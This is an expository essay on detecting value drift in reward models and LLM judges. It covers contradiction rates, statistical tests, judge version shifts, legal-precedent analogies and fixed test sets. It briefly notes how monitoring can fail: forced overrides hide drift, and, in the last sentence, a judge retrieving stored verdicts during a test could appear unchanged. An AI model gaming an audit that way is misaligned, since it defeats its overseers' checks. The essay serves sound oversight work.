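Scores can also change when no system is exploiting them. Suppose a reward model's average score falls from 0.70 in week 1 to 0.62 in week 10. The judge model that produces the scores may have become stricter, perhaps because its supplier released a new version. The reviewers who label cases may have become stricter, so that newer precedents lower the scores. Or the standards may be the same and the answers worse. Stricter judging or labeling is value drift if nobody decided on it. Worse answers aren't value drift, but they also lower the average, and a developer who guesses the wrong cause could retrain a system that was working well or relax a standard that was right.

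Designers of case-based systems call a version of this problem concept drift. Lu, Zhang and Lu noted in *Detecting Change via Competence Model* (2010) that the concepts people care about are more likely to change than to stay stable, and that the change makes predictions from stored cases less accurate.

### How judges and outputs change

Updating a judge model usually changes its standards. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average grade shifted by at least 19 points in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded 125 points higher than its predecessor.

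An average can also hide a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open-weight judges on research proposals. Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on average, which could be chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its comments were specific to each proposal and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. A reward model that failed like this would still produce plausible records, so a developer should also monitor the spread of its scores.

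The outputs can shift for reasons unrelated to the reward model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on topics such as immigration during training. Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and the model reached that level within the first 9% of training steps. Later training on standard preference data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values. When the researchers wrote pairs that did differ in values, one training method raised support for immigration by 0.53 and another barely changed it. WildChat is usually used to teach general instruction-following. Judge models go through the same kind of training, so a developer could accidentally change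 a judge's standards.

### What the record offers

A case record supplies at least five signals.

| Signal | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted verdicts | Among outputs with a forced verdict, the share on which the judge's own verdict goes the other way | Changes in open cases |
| Distinguished precedents | Among precedents whose stated reason applies to an output, the share that the record sets aside | Whether the distinctions are good ones |
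| New factors | The share of distinctions that rely on a factor added in the past three months | Old factors that the coder now reads differently |
| Overruling log | The number of overruled cases, with dates, reasons and approvers | Changes that nobody approved |
| Repeated decisions | The share of a fixed set of cases that gets a different verdict when somebody decides it again | Kinds of output that the set lacks |

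The first signal works only if the developer logs the judge's verdict before any correction. If the design overrides the learned score whenever precedent forces a verdict, the final verdicts never contradict precedent, no matter how far the judge has drifted.

Changes in which cases are cited together can also reveal a shift. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a study of US company bankruptcies that mapped which sections of the law judges cite together. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, sections 363 and 364 were grouped with the provisions on running a bankrupt company. Later they were grouped with the provisions on dividing up its value. If No. 87 first appeared beside other cases about rent and later beside cases about unnamed countries, an auditor would have reason to ask what reviewers now took it to stand for.

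### A rise from 2% to 9%

Suppose precedent forces 400 verdicts a week. The judge's own verdict contradicts 8 of them in week 1 and 36 in week 10, so the rate rises from 2% to 9%. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by the size of difference that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.07 / 0.0161 ≈ 4.3

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are both 400, and p is the rate for both weeks combined, 44 in 800. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur about once in 70,000 comparisons.

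This assumes that the verdicts are independent. If they come from 50 prompts with eight answers each, and the answers to a prompt nearly always get the same verdict, there are effectively 50 verdicts a week and z drops to about 1.5. Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the common practice of running such a test at the 5% level after every new observation, and found a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative treats each observation as a bet that the judge has changed. It raises an alarm only when the accumulated winnings pass a limit that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 10% or less.

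To find the cause, the developer can start from the week 1 judge, case base and outputs, and replace one of them at a time with its week 10 version. The table shows the contradiction rate to expect if there is a single cause.

| Replaced with the week 10 version | If the judge changed | If the labelling standard changed | If the outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Case base only | 2% | 9% | 2% |
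| Outputs only | 2% | 2% | 9% |

The first row relies on Li's proof that only the judge can move the scores when the answers and their human labels stay fixed. Li mixed 200 such answers into a stream of new ones, one for every five items, and then switched the judge from one Gemini model to another. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 fixed answers, used a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 7% of runs. In a harder test, a stricter scoring prompt made the system under evaluation look worse, and the method still attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

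The second row can rise because reviewers applied the same standard to new kinds of question, so a rise doesn't prove that their standard changed. To check, they should decide a sample of week 1 cases again, mixed in with new cases and with the old verdicts hidden, since seeing an earlier verdict tends to bias the new one towards it. This also detects changes in reviewers' views that no new precedent has recorded yet.

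The third row requires the old judge to score new outputs, which may be impossible because suppliers can withdraw models, as one did during Sunkavalli's study. If the new judge mishandles only a kind of answer that first appeared in week 10, replacing one component at a time will not reproduce the rise, so the developer has to replace the judge and the outputs together.

### The smallest drift that anyone could detect

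Many judge models give different verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict, and on 28% of the questions, more than 20% of the verdicts differed. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, reduced the average to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Both models are old and the answers were closely matched, so a current judge would probably be more consistent when precedent determines the verdict.

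This inconsistency makes small rises in the contradiction rate harder to detect. With 400 forced verdicts in each week, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to about 6%. If random reversals put the starting rate at 13.6%, the rate would have to reach about 21% for the same chance of detection. Repeating each verdict and taking the majority helps, but Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. At that number, 400 verdicts would require 4,400 runs.

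Averages are much steadier than single verdicts. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ten repeated runs gave average scores with 95% intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well judges agreed with themselves on individual answers to open-ended questions, and found an alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1, where 1 is perfect agreement. So if a reward model distinguishes No. 87 in March and follows it in September on the same facts, the auditor should run both versions several times before calling the change drift.

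The same caution applies to version changes. When Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, only 12 percentage points more than when they ran the same version twice.

A developer also has to keep the judge's instructions and the form of its verdicts fixed. In Yagubyan's experiment, rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that a Llama model's scores conflicted with its own direct comparisons for 23% of pairs. Switching from scoring to comparing could therefore look like a large change in values.

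### Drift by small distinctions

The contradiction rate can stay at zero while a standard changes a lot, because each new decision can distinguish the earlier ones. *Reason and Precedent in the Law* examines a line of cases about whether a careless supplier owes anything to an injured person with whom it had no contract. Lawyers often treat these cases as a model of legal reasoning. The first is English and the others are from New York.

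| Case | Cause of the injury | Supplier liable? |
|---|---|---|
| *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842) | Unsound mail coach | No |
| *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) | Poison with the wrong label | Yes |
| *Losee v. Clute* (1873) | Exploding steam boiler | No |
| *Devlin v. Smith* (1882) | Collapsing scaffold | Yes |
| *Statler v. Ray* (1909) | Exploding coffee urn | Yes |
| *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) | Car with a defective wheel | Yes |

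The court in *Thomas* made an exception because a mislabelled poison puts life in immediate danger. *Devlin* applied the exception to a scaffold, which is dangerous only if somebody builds it badly. By the time of *MacPherson*, the exception covered anything reasonably certain to endanger life if carelessly made. *MacPherson* distinguished *Losee* on the ground that the boiler's maker had known that its own test would not be the last. None of these decisions expressly overruled an earlier one, but by the end the exception covered most of the cases the rule had once governed.

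A program that checked each decision against the factors on its list at the time could have reported no contradictions at all. The use of distinctions and new factors would have risen, but both also rise when new kinds of dispute reach the courts. A better test is to code the old cases again whenever a new factor joins the list. The coach in *Winterbottom* was also likely to injure someone if badly maintained. Once the file records that, *Winterbottom* ranks the lack of a contract above the danger, *MacPherson* ranks the danger above the lack of a contract, and the contradiction is plain. (The court in *MacPherson* did face this point, and answered that precedents from the age of stagecoaches did not fit modern travel.)

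The table simplifies the history. *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* argues that manufacturers generally owed such a duty from the start of mass-market products. If so, the law changed less than the usual account suggests. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) finds that New York's lower appellate courts hindered the change after *MacPherson* as often as they helped it. An auditor who read only the leading cases would have misjudged how most claims turned out.

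In a consistent case base with a fixed list of factors, distinguishing a case never reverses a verdict that precedent already forces, so this kind of drift is limited to the cases precedent leaves open, where a developer can measure it. Suppose precedent leaves 100 of 200 test outputs open in week 1, and reviewers give those 100 provisional verdicts that don't become precedents, accepting about half. By week 50, new precedents have settled 50 of the 100, 45 of them as rejections. Reviewers have become much stricter without contradicting any earlier precedent.

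### Precedents that outlive their values

Precedent can also cause the opposite problem by keeping a standard fixed when it should change. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it "revolting" to follow a rule merely because it was "laid down in the time of Henry IV". For example, a reviewer might accept an answer that uses the ordinary term for a disability, and a few years later most people might find the term insulting. A reward model bound by that case would still have to accept the term, and no drift signal would show a problem.

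Supporters of binding precedent can reply that people may overrule the case, leaving a dated entry with a reason that lets an auditor tell a deliberate change from drift. The developer has to require such an entry, because in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* a court with the power to overrule does so simply by deciding against a relevant precedent. Somebody also has to notice that the case is out of date.

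An expiry date can remove a precedent even if nobody has noticed that it is outdated. If each precedent lapses after two years unless a reviewer renews it, a case base of 1,700 needs about 850 renewals a year, which is a lot of work. But if reviewers decide each case again before they see the old verdict, the renewals also test for drift in the labelling standard.

A developer could instead give older cases less weight, for example

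weight = 2^(−age/h)

where h is the age at which a case counts half as much as a new one. With h at two years, it takes eight six-year-old cases to match one new case. Such weights suit a vote among similar cases better than binding precedent. Unlike simple priority for the latest decision, they fade old cases gradually. But they fade good precedents as fast as outdated ones, and a verdict can flip on a day when nobody decided anything. Weighting by age therefore produces value drift of its own.

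### When the judge supplies its own precedents

A case base that stores the judge's own verdicts can conceal drift and make it worse. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an answer in an open case because the answer sounds confident. If the system stores that verdict as a precedent, the judge must accept similar answers. Its later verdicts then match its earlier ones, so the contradiction rate falls, and a reviewer who rejects such an answer appears to depart from precedent.

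Many stored verdicts from one judge provide little more information than a single verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked Qwen3 judges the same questions repeatedly and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors in a judge's repeated verdicts. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts provide about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.95), or 1.04, independent ones. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. Verdicts on merely similar cases are probably less correlated, but a shared bias would still affect them all.

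Retraining on such verdicts could add to the bias. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They varied each group's share of the examples from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the examples did. A second round of training on balanced examples removed the lean when it used supervised fine-tuning, but left it almost unchanged when it used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With some methods, no mixture of examples could remove a strong lean. Smaller models trained on the biased models' answers inherited the lean even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who trains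 a new judge on an old one's verdicts is doing something similar, although the models in this study were not judges.

The safest rule is to let only people's decisions bind later cases. The system can log the judge's verdicts separately, and a reviewer who wants to turn one into a precedent should first decide the case without seeing the judge's verdict.

### A fixed test set as the simpler alternative

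A developer who only wants to know whether the judge has changed doesn't need a case base. Sunkavalli calculated that grading the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five updates at least 86% of the time, though detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls that checks first whether the scores still separate good work from bad, then whether the ranking has changed, and only then whether the average has moved.

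A fixed set can also help correct average scores. After Sunkavalli adjusted each version's scores using 100 human-scored essays, the spurious 133-point drop between the two Sonnet models shrank to about 0.1 points. Individual scores are harder to correct. For the Qwen and Gemma updates, Zhang and Yang found that a simple adjustment of the old scores explained less than 8% of the variation in score changes across individual proposals.

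Unlike a fixed test set, the case record depends on a coder. If an update makes the coder less accurate, the contradiction rate may rise even though the judge's standard has not changed, so the developer would also have to test the coder on fixed outputs.

But a fixed test set covers only the outputs chosen for it. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on 48 test proposals and 0.73 stricter on a larger pool. With Gemma, the test set overstated the change, at 0.30 against 0.11. Li adds that human labels stop being a valid reference if the standard behind them changes, so people have to refresh them periodically. The case record covers live outputs, including kinds that nobody foresaw, and can help the auditor locate a problem. If 30 of the 36 contradictions in week 10 involve precedents about unnamed countries, the auditor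 knows which standard to examine, which a lower average on a test set would not reveal.

Detecting drift is a weak reason to build a case base from scratch, since having the judge rescore a few hundred fixed answers will catch most changes for far less money. A developer who already has a case base can use some of its reviewed cases as the fixed set. The developer should prevent the judge from retrieving those cases during the test, because it could copy the stored verdicts and appear unchanged.
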